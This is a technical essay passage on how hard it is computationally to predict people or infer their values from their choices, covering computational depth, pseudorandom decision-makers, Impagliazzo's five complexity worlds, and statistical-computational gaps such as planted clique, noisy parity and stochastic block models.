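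Fast processes rarely produce deep objects. Suppose a fast process produces x with probability 1/2^100. Then x has a fast description of about 100 bits, so its depth can be 60 only if it also has a slow description of about 40 bits. There are fewer than 2^41 descriptions of 40 bits or less, so the objects that have one and that the process produces with this probability have a total probability below 2^41/2^100, or 1/2^59. Hirahara and Nanashima add up such cases to show that the probability that the depth exceeds k is at most proportional to t/2^k, if t is sufficiently larger than the running time of the process. If t is a trillion, the chance that the depth exceeds 60 is about one in a million, ignoring constants.

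Depth also grows slowly, since a fast deterministic calculation can add only about as much depth as the length of its program plus the logarithm of the time limit. A person who starts with little depth will therefore almost always leave a record with little depth.

Depth affects the running time because seed sampling fails on some records. Suppose the failures have a total probability of 1/2^20 under Q_t. With unlimited time, a program could list them, and describing a record by its place among the failures would save about 20 bits compared with its fast description. Every failure therefore has a depth of at least about 20, so the method works on all shallower records. To handle a depth of α, the observer must reduce the total probability of failure to about 1/2^α, which takes time polynomial in 2^α. If the time is proportional to 2^α, a depth of 20 multiplies it by about a million and a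 depth of 100 by about 10^30. The number of observations doesn't depend on depth.

The 2025 paper by Hirahara and Nanashima removes this dependence on the person's depth, but it needs a stronger assumption, that a fast method can produce, for every string, an estimate between the lengths of its shortest slow and shortest fast descriptions, give or take a small margin. This would be true if NP were easy on average. Under this assumption, a learner could predict any process in time polynomial in that process's own running time.

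The same paper constructs a prediction method that needs no unproven assumption. If any fast method can predict the next bit of a kind of sequence to every fixed degree of accuracy, this method can too. So if it is feasible to predict people's behaviour one bit at a time, this method would already do it, although it may be too slow to use in practice.

The guarantee that deep people are rare holds only if a fast process could have generated people. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) points out that all distributions that arise in practice are samplable if the strong Church–Turing thesis is true. The thesis is roughly that an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any physical process, but evolution took so long that even an efficient simulation of it might not be fast.

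### A person whose choices look random

If one-way functions exist, we can design a person whom no fast method can predict. Cryptographers have shown how to turn any one-way function into a pseudorandom function F_k, which anyone who knows the secret key k can compute quickly for any input. Without k, no fast method can distinguish F_k from a table of independent random bits, even if it can choose which inputs to look up.

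Suppose the canteen offers two meals a day, and x is a full description of the day's menu, which never repeats. The customer has one of 2^128 possible 128-bit keys, and chooses the first meal if F_k(x) is 0 and the second if it is 1. If different keys give unrelated choices, each choice rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys. After 128 choices, about one wrong key should still fit the record, and after 150 the chance that any does is about one in four million.

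An observer with unlimited computing power could soon predict this customer very well by guessing the meal that most of the remaining keys would produce. Every wrong guess eliminates at least half of those keys, so the observer can make at most 128 mistakes, no matter how many lunches there are. But a computer that checked a billion keys a second would need about 10^22 years to go through them all once.

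No fast method can do much better than chance, and Goldberg and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose a method could learn from past choices and then predict the next one correctly 51% of the time. We could use it to test whether an unknown source of choices is F_k or a table of random bits, by letting it learn from the source and checking its predictions on new menus. With a random table, past choices contain no information about new menus, so the method would be right half the time. Enough trials would reveal the difference between 50% and 51%, so F_k would not be pseudorandom after all. This argument is about how difficulty grows with the length of the key. For a fixed length of 128 bits, we must also assume that no attack is much faster than trying all the keys.

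If this customer really wants the chosen meal each day, all three inference tasks are infeasible. A helper choosing from a new menu will be wrong about half the time. The behaviour has a short explanation, the key plus a program for F, but finding it is infeasible because anyone who found it could predict the customer. By contrast, if one-way functions did not exist, the learning theorem would require 128,000 observations to come within 0.1 of the true odds nine times out of ten, again ignoring constants.

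The mechanism behind the customer's behaviour could be simple and still be hard to infer. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that one artificial neuron, repeatedly fed its own outputs, can simulate any polynomial-time computation with only polynomial overhead. So if one-way functions exist, no fast method can learn all such neurons from their inputs and final answers alone.

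The customer is still contrived, because the choices have nothing to do with what is on the menu. If the canteen raised the price of one meal by a cent, the customer would be as likely as not to switch, and might switch back after another cent. Real people usually make similar choices in similar situations. If a fast method could detect such a regularity, such as someone often buying soup, an observer could use it to predict that person's choices better than chance, which no fast method can do for this customer.

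Successful predictions of real people therefore don't conflict with the existence of one-way functions. Goldberg and colleagues add that the success of machine learning doesn't either, because nobody has shown that current methods can learn every function a small circuit can compute.

Some unpredictable choices hide nothing that a helper needs to know. A thrifty customer might use F_k only to decide between two equally cheap soups. No fast method could predict which soup the customer would buy, but a helper could buy either one without loss.

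## What inference would be like in each of Impagliazzo's five worlds

Whether fast methods could predict every possible person depends on whether one-way functions exist. Nobody knows whether they do, or whether NP problems are easy on average. In 1995 Impagliazzo sorted the possible answers into five worlds and imagined life in each, using a story about Professor Grouse, the teacher who told the young Carl Friedrich Gauss to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. To get revenge, Grouse needs a problem that Gauss cannot solve but whose solution Grouse can show the class afterwards. In value inference, the person is like Grouse because they start with the values and act on them. The observer, like Gauss, has to work out the values from the acts.

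The table shows what each world would mean for the three inference tasks. "Proved" means the entry follows from published theorems if we live in that world. "Limited by information" means the record doesn't determine the answer, so more computing time wouldn't help. As before, D is the process that generates people and situations. Theorists have studied prediction directly, but nobody seems to have published the entries for recovery, or for explanations that consist of values and a planner. Those entries come from applying general theorems to the two tasks.

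| World | What is true there | Prediction | Explanation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or near enough | Proved feasible for everyone | Proved feasible for every record | Proved feasible with the program for D; otherwise limited by information |
| Heuristica | NP is hard in the worst case but easy on average | Proved feasible for everyone | Proved feasible for nearly all records | Proved feasible for nearly all records with the program for D; otherwise limited by information |
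| Pessiland | NP is hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | Proved feasible for nearly everyone; open for everyone | Proved infeasible for some possible populations; open for real people | Same as in Heuristica |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | Proved infeasible for some possible populations; open for real people | Same as for prediction | Same as for prediction, even with the program for D; without it, also limited by information |
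| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Same as in Minicrypt | Same as in Minicrypt | Same as in Minicrypt |

Impagliazzo ignores whether a method that takes n^100 steps is really usable, and assumes that if a fast method exists, people know about it. "Feasible" in the table has the same generous meaning.

### Algorithmica

In Algorithmica, if we can check a proposed solution quickly, we can also find one quickly, so Gauss could solve any problem Grouse could set. An observer could find the shortest account of any record by asking whether one of at most k bits exists and lowering k until the answer is no.

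Impagliazzo expected this to transform machine learning. Given enough examples of an expert's work, a computer could find the simplest program that gives the same results. It could learn to parse English from correct and incorrect sentences, without any knowledge of grammar, provided that people parse it using some reasonably simple procedure. Nobody could prove their identity by what they knew or how they wrote, because a learning method could "simply learn to mimic the behavior of another machine or person", so a bank would have to rely on physical measurements, such as fingerprints.

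Mimicry would still take data, and more of it for people with longer descriptions.

Impagliazzo also notes that a computer in Algorithmica could estimate the probability of an event from the observed facts, even if things could have happened in exponentially many ways. For an observer with the program for D, the event could be that the customer is thrifty or cares about animal welfare. The customer with a hundred possible concerns would then pose no difficulty. But an observer without the program would only reach Armstrong and Mindermann's problem sooner. The shortest account of a record might well have a planner that ignores the values, and that account would be useless to a helper.

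### Heuristica

In Heuristica, hard problems exist but are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss couldn't solve in a day, and a year to find one that Gauss couldn't solve in a month. The problems we meet in life usually aren't chosen with that much effort to be hard, so Heuristica might seem as good as Algorithmica.

Impagliazzo gives a reason for doubt. In Heuristica, the time needed to solve a problem may depend on how long the problem took to think up. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution suggests the next problem. If the first problem takes an hour to think up, it takes two more to solve, so the second problem takes three hours of work to reach, the third takes nine, and the twentieth takes over a billion. Human behaviour can involve similar chains. For example, a customer may work out a colleague's tastes and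 order what the colleague will admire, and the colleague may have acquired those tastes by working out someone else's.

In Heuristica, the explanation task would be feasible for nearly all records from any samplable population. Finding the shortest account that matches a person in every possible situation might not be feasible. Impagliazzo illustrates the problem with a chip designer who wants the smallest circuit for a job. The designer needs to check that a candidate circuit never gives a wrong output. A fast method can check most circuits, but the smallest ones could all be among the exceptions. The ordinary explanation task avoids this problem because anyone can check an account of a fixed record by running it.

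If one-way functions do not exist, a fast learner can predict nearly everyone in a samplable population, but it may fail on people with great computational depth. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, prove a stronger guarantee. If errorless methods can solve NP problems on average, one fast learner can predict every person whom a fast program can simulate, however rare or strange. Suppose an s-bit program generates the person's record in t steps. As in the earlier theorem, a number of observations proportional to s/(ε²δ) is enough for the learner's prediction at a randomly chosen point in the record to be within ε of the true odds with probability at least 1 − δ. The observer must give the learner limits on s and t.

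The running time is polynomial in 1/ε and t^(1/δ), which counts as fast for any fixed δ. But if t is a million and the learner must succeed nine times out of ten (δ = 0.1), t^(1/δ) is 10^60. This is only an upper bound, and it is much lower if the observations are independent draws, as they are for a customer with no memory. The observer can then run the learner several times with a modest δ, and the running time no longer grows exponentially in 1/δ.

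Ease on average can lead to a guarantee for everyone because the learner relies on estimates of how far strings can be compressed. Earlier work by Hirahara and others showed how to get such estimates for every string from a method that works only on random ones. The construction starts with a record x, rewritten in a redundant code. It then lists k random questions about the rewritten record, such as whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd, along with their answers.

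If x has a fast description much shorter than k bits, the list is compressible, because anyone with the questions and that description can work out the answers. If x has no description of about k bits, even a slow one, no fast test can distinguish the answers from coin tosses, because such a test could be used to describe x in about k bits. The observer can therefore apply the average-case method to the list, which is typical even when x isn't. An errorless method never classifies a compressible list as random.

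To make a prediction, the learner splits the record in two. It treats the earlier part as a hint and looks for programs that can use it to generate the later part. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that this avoids the deep strings on which average-case methods fail.

They also show that a helper in Heuristica could act well without finding anyone's values. Suppose the customer ends each day by rating how much they would have enjoyed each of the four meals, on a scale from 0 to 1. A helper could learn to pick a meal each morning with an expected loss at most ε above the minimum, on all but a fraction δ of days. The number of days required is again proportional to s/(ε²δ). This is close to the recovery task, but only because the helper assumes the ratings are true, when a sufficiently perverse customer would write down the opposite of the truth.

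### Pessiland

Impagliazzo calls Pessiland the worst of all possible worlds, because it has neither general methods for solving problems nor cryptography. Grouse could set problems that neither he nor Gauss could solve. If some process generated hard problems together with their solutions, the function from its coin tosses to the problem would be one-way, since anyone who recovered the tosses could rerun the process and get the solution. Pessiland has no one-way functions, so it has no such process.

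This makes Pessiland a fairly good place to infer values. People's behaviour comes from their values, so a person is like a teacher who picks the solution first and then writes the problem. An observer with the program for D could recover typical people's values as far as the record determines them, and an observer without it could still predict nearly everyone. Nobody has proved that a fast learner in Pessiland could predict everyone, as one could in Heuristica. Hirahara and Nanashima have proposed "Learnabilica" as another name for Pessiland.

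Finding short explanations may be infeasible, however. Nanashima and Hirahara study an observer who sees random examples, each consisting of a situation and a yes-or-no response. The observer has to tell two cases apart:

- Some fast program of s bits gives the right response with probability at least 1 − ε.
- Every program of up to σ × s bits gives the right response with probability at most 1/2 + γ/2.

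Here ε and γ are close to zero. A larger σ widens the gap between the cases, which makes the task easier. The difficulty depends on how σ compares with ℓ, the number of hint bits needed to generate an example. If σ is ℓ^(1−o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as ℓ grows, the problem is complete for DistNP under a suitable distribution, so it is hard on average exactly when NP is. If σ is a certain constant times ℓ, the problem is hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist. Pessiland is therefore the world in which the first version is hard and the second is easy.

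The hard distribution comes from the reduction, and it looks nothing like a human population. The reduction starts from an NP-hard problem that resembles stocking a kitchen. Each recipe combines at most ℓ ingredients with "and" and "or", as in "onions, and either butter or oil". The task is to find the cheapest set of ingredients that is enough to make nearly all the recipes. The reduction gives each ingredient a random key, with longer keys for more expensive ingredients. It then uses secret sharing, a cryptographic way to split a secret into pieces, to turn each recipe into situations where a program can work out the right response only if it contains the keys to enough ingredients for that recipe. The shortest accurate program therefore contains the keys to the cheapest set.

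Everyday choices may have a much smaller ℓ. Suppose a simple process draws menus and a customer says yes or no to each. Generating an example requires only one hint, the customer's response, so ℓ is 1 however complicated the customer is. (Nanashima and Hirahara make the same observation about a table of random responses.) In Pessiland, a fast method could estimate the length of the shortest accurate program for typical customers to within a constant factor. Nanashima and Hirahara's hardness result would apply only if the situations themselves contained a great deal of hidden structure.

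An observer with the program for D could also produce an account by drawing a random seed that fits the record and reading off the values and planner it generates. Given the record, these have nearly the same distribution as the person's real values and planner, so the account is about as long as the true one on average. It fails the explanation task only if the true account is much longer than the shortest one that works. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are considerably longer than degenerate ones. If they are right, a helper is better off with the longer account, even if it fails the task.

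### Minicrypt and Cryptomania

Grouse finally wins in Minicrypt. To set a problem, he picks a random x, computes f(x) for a one-way function f, and asks Gauss for an input that gives the same output. In Cryptomania, Grouse and a favourite pupil could also agree on a problem that the two of them can solve but Gauss can't, even though Gauss hears everything they say.

Both worlds allow customers like the one who uses a secret key to make lunch choices that look random. For a population of such customers, all three tasks are infeasible. Having the program for D doesn't help, because it shows only that each customer's key is random. Goldberg and colleagues rank five learning tasks, from predicting every fast process down to doing slightly better than a coin toss on typical yes-or-no functions. One-way functions rule out all five, so no fast method could be guaranteed to work for every person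 a computer could simulate.

This implies nothing about real people, because a guarantee could still hold for a narrower class of people that includes all of them, and a method could work on them without any guarantee.

In Cryptomania, but not in Minicrypt, there could be a customer who chooses quickly and whose choices an observer can generate examples of but not predict. The customer publishes a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages, and keeps the private key needed to decrypt them. Each menu is an encrypted bit, and the customer orders soup if the bit is 0 and steak if it is 1. An observer can encrypt a million bits to produce a million menus, each with the order the customer would place, without meeting the customer. But these examples don't help the observer predict the order from a menu that someone else has encrypted. Such a customer can't exist in Minicrypt because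 the arrangement is itself a public-key cipher, and Minicrypt has no public-key encryption.

### Which world is ours

Impagliazzo called Cryptomania the closest to the real world, because nobody had broken the public-key ciphers then in use, but he didn't guess which world we live in. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, reports that most computer scientists would say we live in Cryptomania or Minicrypt. Goldberg and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that we still don't know.

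Some cryptographers believe that more than public-key encryption is possible. *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026) describes a strong consensus in the field that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This scrambles programs so that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no fast method can tell which of them a scrambled copy came from. The paper proves that strong obfuscation, together with a conjecture about the lengths of logical proofs, implies that public-key encryption exists.

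Obfuscation could also defeat an observer who tries to learn someone's values by reading their program. Suppose a thrifty customer and a perverse one run on programs of the same size and always make the same choices. If both programs were scrambled, no fast method could tell them apart. Brains may be hard to read, but there is no reason to think anything has scrambled them this way.

The main dispute is whether we live in Cryptomania or Minicrypt. Impagliazzo warned in 1995 that public-key cryptography was "fragile at best", because every known system relied on a few problems in number theory, and a quantum computer could solve two of the main ones. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, published by AI Frontiers, raises the possibility that any mathematical structure neat enough to let strangers agree on a secret is also neat enough for an eavesdropper to exploit. Willison (2026) quotes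 a commenter who welcomes AI's growing skill at breaking ciphers while engineers are replacing the old systems, unless AI defeats all the hard problems or we live in Minicrypt. The dispute matters little for value inference, since one-way functions exist in both worlds.

A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out Algorithmica, at least in its strict form, but not the other four worlds. To rule out Heuristica, someone would have to prove that if NP is easy on average, it is easy in every case. The NP-hardness proofs for shopping records and multiple motives would then imply that each of these inference problems is hard on average for some samplable population, unless NP problems are easy in every case. If theorists also ruled out Pessiland, either every record would be easy to explain or unpredictable people would be possible.

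Theorists have made some progress on Heuristica. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* is about a version of Heuristica for the polynomial hierarchy. Theorists would have to rule out this version before they could rule out Heuristica itself. Hirahara proved in 2021 that if the whole hierarchy is easy on average, every problem in it can be solved in 2^O(n/log n) steps in the worst case. Ignoring constants, that is about 10^30 steps for n = 1,000, compared with 10^301 for 2^n.

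The 2026 paper shows that excluding this version of Heuristica, which would close the remaining gap, is equivalent to proving that if the easier of two compression problems is feasible, so is the harder one. In both, an observer has to distinguish strings with a short description that runs in t steps from strings with no description of about that length, even under a longer time limit. The longer limit is a power of t in the easier problem and t plus a power of the string's length in the harder one. If t is a million, the string has 1,000 bits and both powers are squares, the longer limits are a trillion steps and two million. In both problems, the descriptions may also call on a solver for problems in the hierarchy.

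The paper also proves that any such argument needs techniques that do not relativize. A technique relativizes if it still works when every program can consult the same oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers one kind of question. Relativizing techniques cannot prove a claim that some oracle makes false.

The same obstacle applies to Pessiland. *Quantum Pessiland* (Chen, Morimae and Yamakawa, 2026) describes two oracles that Wee used in 2006 to construct an artificial Pessiland. The first contains a random pairing of strings. It can confirm that two strings are partners, but it doesn't name a string's partner. The second solves any problem that needs only a polynomial amount of memory. Finding a string's partner is hard on average, because guesses almost never succeed. But a process that generates problems can't guess partners either, so it would behave almost identically if the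 first oracle always answered no. The second oracle can then recover the process's coin tosses. A person in this world couldn't use the pairing to hide their values, because their own brain couldn't find the partners.

Quantum processes might be an exception. Even without one-way functions, a quantum computer might be able to generate a puzzle together with its answer so that no fast method could find the answer from the puzzle. If people worked like this, their values could stay hidden even in Pessiland. Chen and colleagues construct oracles that make NP problems hard on average even for quantum computers but rule out such puzzles and almost all other quantum cryptography.

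Nanashima and Hirahara think their narrow gap between ℓ^(1−o(1)) and a multiple of ℓ suggests that Pessiland is very unlikely to exist, but they don't say that a proof is near. Their hardness result for the kitchen problem can't be extended to a large enough multiple of ℓ unless there are short interactive proofs that NP problems have no solution, which theorists doubt. An earlier theorem also implies that the usual reductions, in which all queries are fixed in advance, are unlikely to close the gap. They think reductions in which each query depends on earlier answers are more promising.

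Beliefs about hardness can be wrong. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard hypotheses with an algorithm discovered by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and for decades nobody had found a substantially faster one. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the distance between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. The new methods take n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps.

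The result only lowers the exponents in the running times. With a million numbers, the new 3SUM method saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring constants. Both problems were already solvable in polynomial time, so the result doesn't rule out any of the five worlds, and it doesn't speed up satisfiability. To rule out Minicrypt and Cryptomania, someone would have to invert every candidate one-way function in polynomial time, which would be a far larger improvement.

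Still, the evidence for the two hypotheses resembled the evidence for one-way functions. Many researchers had failed to find better methods, and reductions connected the problems to others that researchers had also failed to improve on. Those reductions then allowed one new algorithm to speed up many problems at once. In cryptography, a fast way to invert the function that Levin constructed in 1985 would show that no one-way functions exist.

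## Simple random distributions on which inference is hard

Inference problems can be hard without being as contrived as the earlier examples, in which one customer's prices encoded a list of quarrelling dinner guests and another customer used a cipher to choose lunch. Theorists have found many problems where a simple random process, such as tossing coins, generates the instance and the data determine the answer, but nobody knows a fast way to compute it. They call this a statistical-computational gap.

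### Random set meals

In the canteen's set meal, every course has several possible reasons to appeal, and the customer buys the meal only if every course appeals. Suppose the canteen draws k reasons for each course at random. If the meal has few courses, some value function would almost certainly lead to a purchase, and if it has many, almost certainly none would. The change is abrupt. According to physicists' calculations, it happens at about 4.27 courses per possible concern when k is 3. For large k, *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses* (2025) gives the threshold as about

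2^k ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2

courses per concern, whereas the best known method finds a suitable value function only up to about 2^k (ln k)/k. When k is 20, these formulas give about 727,000 and 157,000.

Part of the evidence for this gap is a barrier called the overlap gap property, which *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) explains. In its simplest form, any two good solutions, even to slightly different meals, either agree on nearly everything or disagree on a great deal. Suppose the canteen replaces the courses one at a time until none of the originals is left. The last solution has to be very different from the first, so a method whose answers change gradually must at some point give an answer at an intermediate distance from the first, where there are no good solutions. This rules out many natural methods, but *Contested Cluster Selectors* (2026) notes that it doesn't directly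 rule out methods that process the whole input at once and can jump between answers. The gap may also be tiny when each course has only a few reasons (small k). *Algorithmic thresholds in combinatorial optimization depend on the time scaling* (2025) reports that local search then solves almost all typical instances in polynomial time very close to the threshold.

In value inference, the canteen has to start from a real customer's values and keep only the courses that appeal, so the courses reveal something about those values. A random reason applies to the customer with probability 1/2, but each reason in a course that appeals applies with probability 4/7, because at least one of the course's three reasons has to apply. An observer can therefore infer each of the customer's concerns by going with the majority of the courses that mention it. If the meal has 100 courses per concern, about 300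 of them mention price, and the probability that the majority correctly shows whether the customer cares about price is over 99%.

The clue disappears if the canteen also leaves out every course with exactly two applicable reasons. Each remaining course then has one or three, and any given reason applies with probability 1/2. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) calls this kind of concealment quiet planting.

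### Noisy parity

In this last meal, an odd number of reasons apply to each course, so each course gives the observer a linear equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. A program can solve these equations by Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations together to cancel unknowns.

Errors make this much harder. Suppose there are 10,000 possible concerns, and the observer hears the customer's verdicts on random courses that each involve three of them. The customer likes a course if they hold an odd number of its three concerns, but 10% of the verdicts are mistakes. Tens of thousands of verdicts are enough to determine the customer's values, but Wein reports that theorists believe finding those values is hard until the number of verdicts reaches about n^1.5, where n is the number of concerns. That is a million verdicts here. Gaussian elimination fails because adding equations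 also adds their errors, and a sum of 20 equations is right only about 51% of the time.

In the standard version, called learning parity with noise, a dish can involve any number of concerns. As *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) defines it, the secret is a string s of d random bits, and the observer repeatedly receives a random string x together with

y = s₁x₁ + … + s_d x_d + e (mod 2)

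where the error e is 1 with some fixed probability below 1/2. If d is 100 and the error rate is 10%, each verdict carries at most about 0.53 bits of information, so about 190 verdicts could in principle determine s. Nobody knows a fast method, however many verdicts the observer collects. The best known one, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, takes about 2^(d/log d) steps, ignoring constants.

The problem is easier if the customer cares about only a few things. If the customer has three concerns out of a possible 100, an observer can try all 161,700 sets. But there are about 10^23 sets of ten out of 1,000, and *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition* (2025) reports that the best known method reduces the exponent only by a constant factor.

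Noisy parity is thought to be hard mainly because researchers have failed to find a better method for solving it. The evidence is stronger for a related problem called learning with errors, which uses remainders modulo a larger number, because a fast method for typical instances would also solve the worst cases of certain lattice problems. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) describes the corresponding results for noisy parity as much more limited. The main earlier result covers only verdicts barely more reliable than coin tosses. Lattice problems can also be attacked. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that unreleased Claude models found a theoretical quantum attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two encryption standards.

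An observer who can choose the dishes has a much easier task. The observer can pick two dishes that differ only in whether they contain meat. If the customer makes no mistakes, the two verdicts differ exactly when the customer cares about meat. If each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong, the comparison is right 82% of the time, and the observer can repeat it with other pairs of dishes until the answer is clear.

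### A hidden circle of people who agree

Other gaps arise when the observer compares people with each other. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each pair among a million customers agrees about lunch, except that everyone in one hidden group agrees with each other. Finding that group is the planted clique problem.

Among n customers, the largest circle that forms by chance has about 2 log₂ n members, or 40 when n is a million. An exhaustive search can find a hidden circle slightly larger than that, but it takes about n^(log₂ n) steps, or 10^120, ignoring constants. Known fast methods need a circle of about √n members, or 1,000. The number of people a customer agrees with typically varies by about 500 by chance. Members of a circle of 10,000 agree with about 5,000 more people than other customers do, so a program can find them by counting how many people each customer agrees with.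 Members of a circle of 100 agree with only about 50 more, which is too small a difference to detect this way.

*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) gives faster methods for circles whose size is a fixed fraction of √n. A circle of 0.332√n takes about n^2.37 steps, and one of 0.076√n takes about n^4.2. In a population of a million, ignoring constants, that is about 10^14 steps for a circle of 332 and 10^25 for a circle of 76. The exponent keeps rising as the fraction shrinks, so the result doesn't close the gap.

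Much of the evidence for this gap concerns low-degree methods, which add up counts of small patterns such as links and triangles. Wein describes a rule of thumb that no polynomial-time method will find the answer if patterns with slightly more than log n links don't reveal it. For planted clique, methods that use patterns of up to roughly log² n links fail when the circle is much smaller than √n. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) proves similar limits for detecting several circles at once.

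The rule isn't a theorem. It fails for error-free parity problems, which Gaussian elimination solves even though small patterns reveal nothing. In 2018, Samuel Hopkins proposed a precise version that excluded such cases by requiring the problem to tolerate some noise. A 2025 counterexample built from an error-correcting code refuted that version. Still, Wein lists dozens of problems where the rule's predictions match what the best known methods can do.

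Failed searches for better methods are also weaker evidence of hardness than they used to be. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that longstanding open problems in theoretical computer science are being solved in quick succession. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models refuted the hypothesis that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. However, Anthropic's method beats exhaustive search only on formulas with more than 10^10000 variables, and neither result gives a polynomial-time method for the random problems here. Cryptographers still rely on these gaps. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) builds public-key encryption from planted clique and a form of noisy parity. If its assumptions are right, we live in Cryptomania,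 the scenario in which secure public-key encryption exists.

### Hidden groups with different values

A more realistic population has several groups, and people in the same group only tend to agree. Suppose n customers fall into q groups of about equal size, and the members of each group share the same values. The observer sees only a list of pairs who have agreed about a lunch. A pair from the same group appears on the list with probability a/n, and a pair from different groups with probability b/n. This is the stochastic block model, which Chin, Mossel and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound*, describe with two quantities:

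d = (a + (q − 1)b)/q

λ = (a − b)/(a + (q − 1)b)

Here d is the average number of links per customer, and λ measures how strongly links tend to connect people in the same group. The Kesten–Stigum threshold is dλ² = 1. The table shows one population on each side of the threshold, each half thrifty and half gourmet.

| a | b | Links within own group | Links with other group | d | λ | dλ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
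| 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In the first population, fast methods can sort customers into groups better than chance. In the second, 70% of a customer's links are still with people who share the customer's values, but if the population is large, no method, however slow, can do noticeably better than guessing.

To see why the threshold involves λ², suppose we know the groups of all the people exactly four links away from a customer, about 5⁴ = 625 of them. Each link multiplies the tendency to match by λ, so the customer's own group leads by about 625 × 0.6⁴ = 81 people in the first population and 625 × 0.4⁴ = 16 in the second. Chance alone would typically give one group a lead of about √625 = 25. Each additional link multiplies the ratio of the expected lead to the chance lead by √(dλ²), so distant people provide useful evidence only if dλ² is above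 1.

Even with a perfect division into groups, the observer would know who shares values with whom, but not what those values are. For example, they wouldn't know which group is thrifty.

With two groups, fast methods work whenever the list contains enough information, so there is no gap. The same is true for three or four groups if d is large. With five or more, exhaustive search can sometimes succeed below the threshold.

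Suppose a million customers fall into 100 groups and λ is 0.1. The threshold is then 100 links per customer. If each customer has 70, about 7.6 of them are within the customer's own group, compared with 0.7 if links ignored the groups. An exhaustive search can look for a division that puts this many links inside groups. There are about 100^n divisions, but one unrelated to the true division is very unlikely to do this well by chance. A counting argument shows that from about 55 links per customer, every division that puts enough links inside groups resembles the true one. Chance is a bigger problem with two groups, because any equal division puts about half the links inside groups and the true one can at most double that, whereas with 100 groups the true division can beat chance by a factor of up to 100.

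Theorists conjecture that no fast method can find the groups when there are between 55 and 100 links per customer. Chin and colleagues proved that low-degree methods fail below the threshold if the number of groups is much smaller than √n. *Low degree conjecture implies sharp computational thresholds in stochastic block model* (2025) argues that a form of the low-degree conjecture would rule out all fast methods there.

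However, part of the expected gap has closed. Chin and colleagues found that with more than √n groups, a fast method can succeed below the old threshold by counting walks through the network that never go straight back along the link they just took. For n^χ groups, they propose replacing dλ² with dλ^(1/χ). With a million customers in 10,000 groups of 100, χ is 2/3. If λ is still 0.1, the method needs about 32 links per customer, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 100 at the old threshold. Carpentier and Giraud (2025), in *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities*, then proved that low-degree methods fail below the new threshold, however dense the links are, and that fast methods succeed above it in some denser networks as well as in sparse ones.

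### Smoothed analysis and neural networks

Smoothed analysis is another way to test whether a problem is hard only in contrived cases. An adversary chooses the instance, and then every number in it changes slightly at random. A method passes the test if it is fast on nearly all the changed instances, although its running time may grow polynomially as the changes get smaller.

Small random changes often make worst-case instances easy to solve. For example, finding the best combination of dishes within a fixed budget is NP-hard. A program can discard any combination that costs more than another without being better. An adversary can choose prices and values so that exponentially many combinations remain, but after small random changes to the values, only polynomially many remain on average.

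The shopping records that encoded quarrelling dinner guests are less sensitive to small changes. The customer bought a dish for $10 when the others cost $9 or $11, so changing every price by a few cents doesn't affect which dishes were cheaper. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) uses similar margins to show that smoothing doesn't make all neural networks easy to learn.

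In one model, a customer's brain is a small neural network. Its input is a list of numbers describing a dish, each drawn from a bell curve, and its output is how much the customer wants the dish. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. An observer sees examples of dishes with the customer's responses and has to predict the responses to new dishes. A polynomial number of examples would be enough if the observer had unlimited computing time.

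Earlier researchers found a fast method that works for two-layer networks after small random changes to the weights. Daniely and colleagues prove that no fast method works for three-layer networks, even after such changes, if local pseudorandom generators exist. These generators are functions that stretch a short random secret into a much longer string that looks random, although each output bit depends on only k bits of the secret.

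The proof builds the secret into the weights of the network. A random dish sometimes encodes a choice of k secret bits, and the network's response then gives the corresponding output bit. An observer who could learn the network from some of these responses could predict the rest, so the string of output bits would not look random after all. The argument resembles the one for the customer who ran a cipher, but here the weights also change at random. Before these changes, the input to each critical neuron is either at most −1 or at least 2. The changes move each input by at most 1/2, so its sign stays the same.

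The dishes in the theorem are random, but an adversary designs the network and chooses how small the changes to its weights are, so the theorem doesn't show that the problem would stay hard under large random changes. The network also outputs zero for all but about e^(−k) of the dishes. If k is 5, a program that always predicts zero is right more than 99% of the time, and the observer fails only because the theorem requires an even smaller error.

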